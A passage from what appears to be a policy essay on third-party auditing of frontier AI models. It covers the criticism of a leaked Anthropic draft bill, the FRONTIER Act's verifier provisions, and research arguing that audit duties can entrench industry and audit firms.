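The draft also made it hard to act on a bad finding. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

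Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, since some disasters can't be undone.

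Cimino's worry is reasonable, because an official could threaten to block a model for political reasons. That is a reason to allow a quick appeal to a court, which the FRONTIER Act also provides. But it isn't a reason to let evaluators certify themselves, since licensing auditors gives the government little power over any particular model.

The draft would also have overridden state frontier AI laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role, including in standards for independent evaluators. Amodei's call in November for a federal minimum went further. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Still, in the same month that it invited METR, Anthropic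 was privately suggesting a law that would have let its competitors hire almost anyone as an auditor.

### Whether audit duties strengthen the firms they cover

AI Now argued in 2023 that audits are popular with the technology industry because companies can treat them as a cost of doing business. Audit rules require companies to test, document and report, but they don't forbid anything. They also draw attention away from firmer rules and from whether anyone should build a system at all, even one that works perfectly. AI Now adds that companies have led the design of audit tools, while business groups resist stricter law. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks instead.

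The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is open to this criticism because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company that promised only the minimum would find its audit easier to pass than one that promised more.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, are more concerned about the auditors. They studied the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, as well as companies' consultation responses and auditing firms' advertising. They argue that when a law recognises certain firms as auditors, those firms gain much of the power to decide what its vague terms mean. Large accounting firms would bring standard procedures, subcontractors and tight deadlines, which might displace the more ambitious methods researchers had developed.

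They wrote before platforms published their first audits, and they were right about who would get much of the work. It is harder to tell whether the methods suffered, because nobody had audited these platforms with full access before, so there are no earlier results to compare. The FRONTIER Act also allows subcontracting but keeps the main verifier responsible for everything its subcontractors do. It would have a government watchdog report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they are independent of the industry. Those reports might reveal that a few large firms were taking over the market before the takeover was complete.

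Supporters of audit duties reply that even a poor one produces evidence and trains people. Local Law 144 supports the claim about evidence. Wright and colleagues could measure how rarely employers published audits only because the law required publication, and the Comptroller could expose weak enforcement only because there was a law to enforce. Lawmakers elsewhere can learn from this well-documented failure, though that does little for applicants rejected in New York.

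King expects guaranteed demand to draw former AI engineers, insurance experts and staff of government safety institutes into verification. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that federal third-party evaluation would build capacity quickly and show outsiders how developers use their models internally. Capacity seems likely to grow for frontier models, where the shortage of auditors is severe and a few companies can pay well. It is less certain that new auditors would learn to be critical, since auditors who earn their living from a narrow checklist have little reason to push for broader audits.

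AI Now prefers inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a clear legal standard, as Australia's competition authority did with the ranking algorithm of the travel site Trivago. Neither the company nor its auditor then decides what counts as harm. But a legislature has to agree on the standard, and the regulator needs the skill to test for it. A government that passed such a rule for frontier models today would need to hire from the same small group of people who already evaluate those models.
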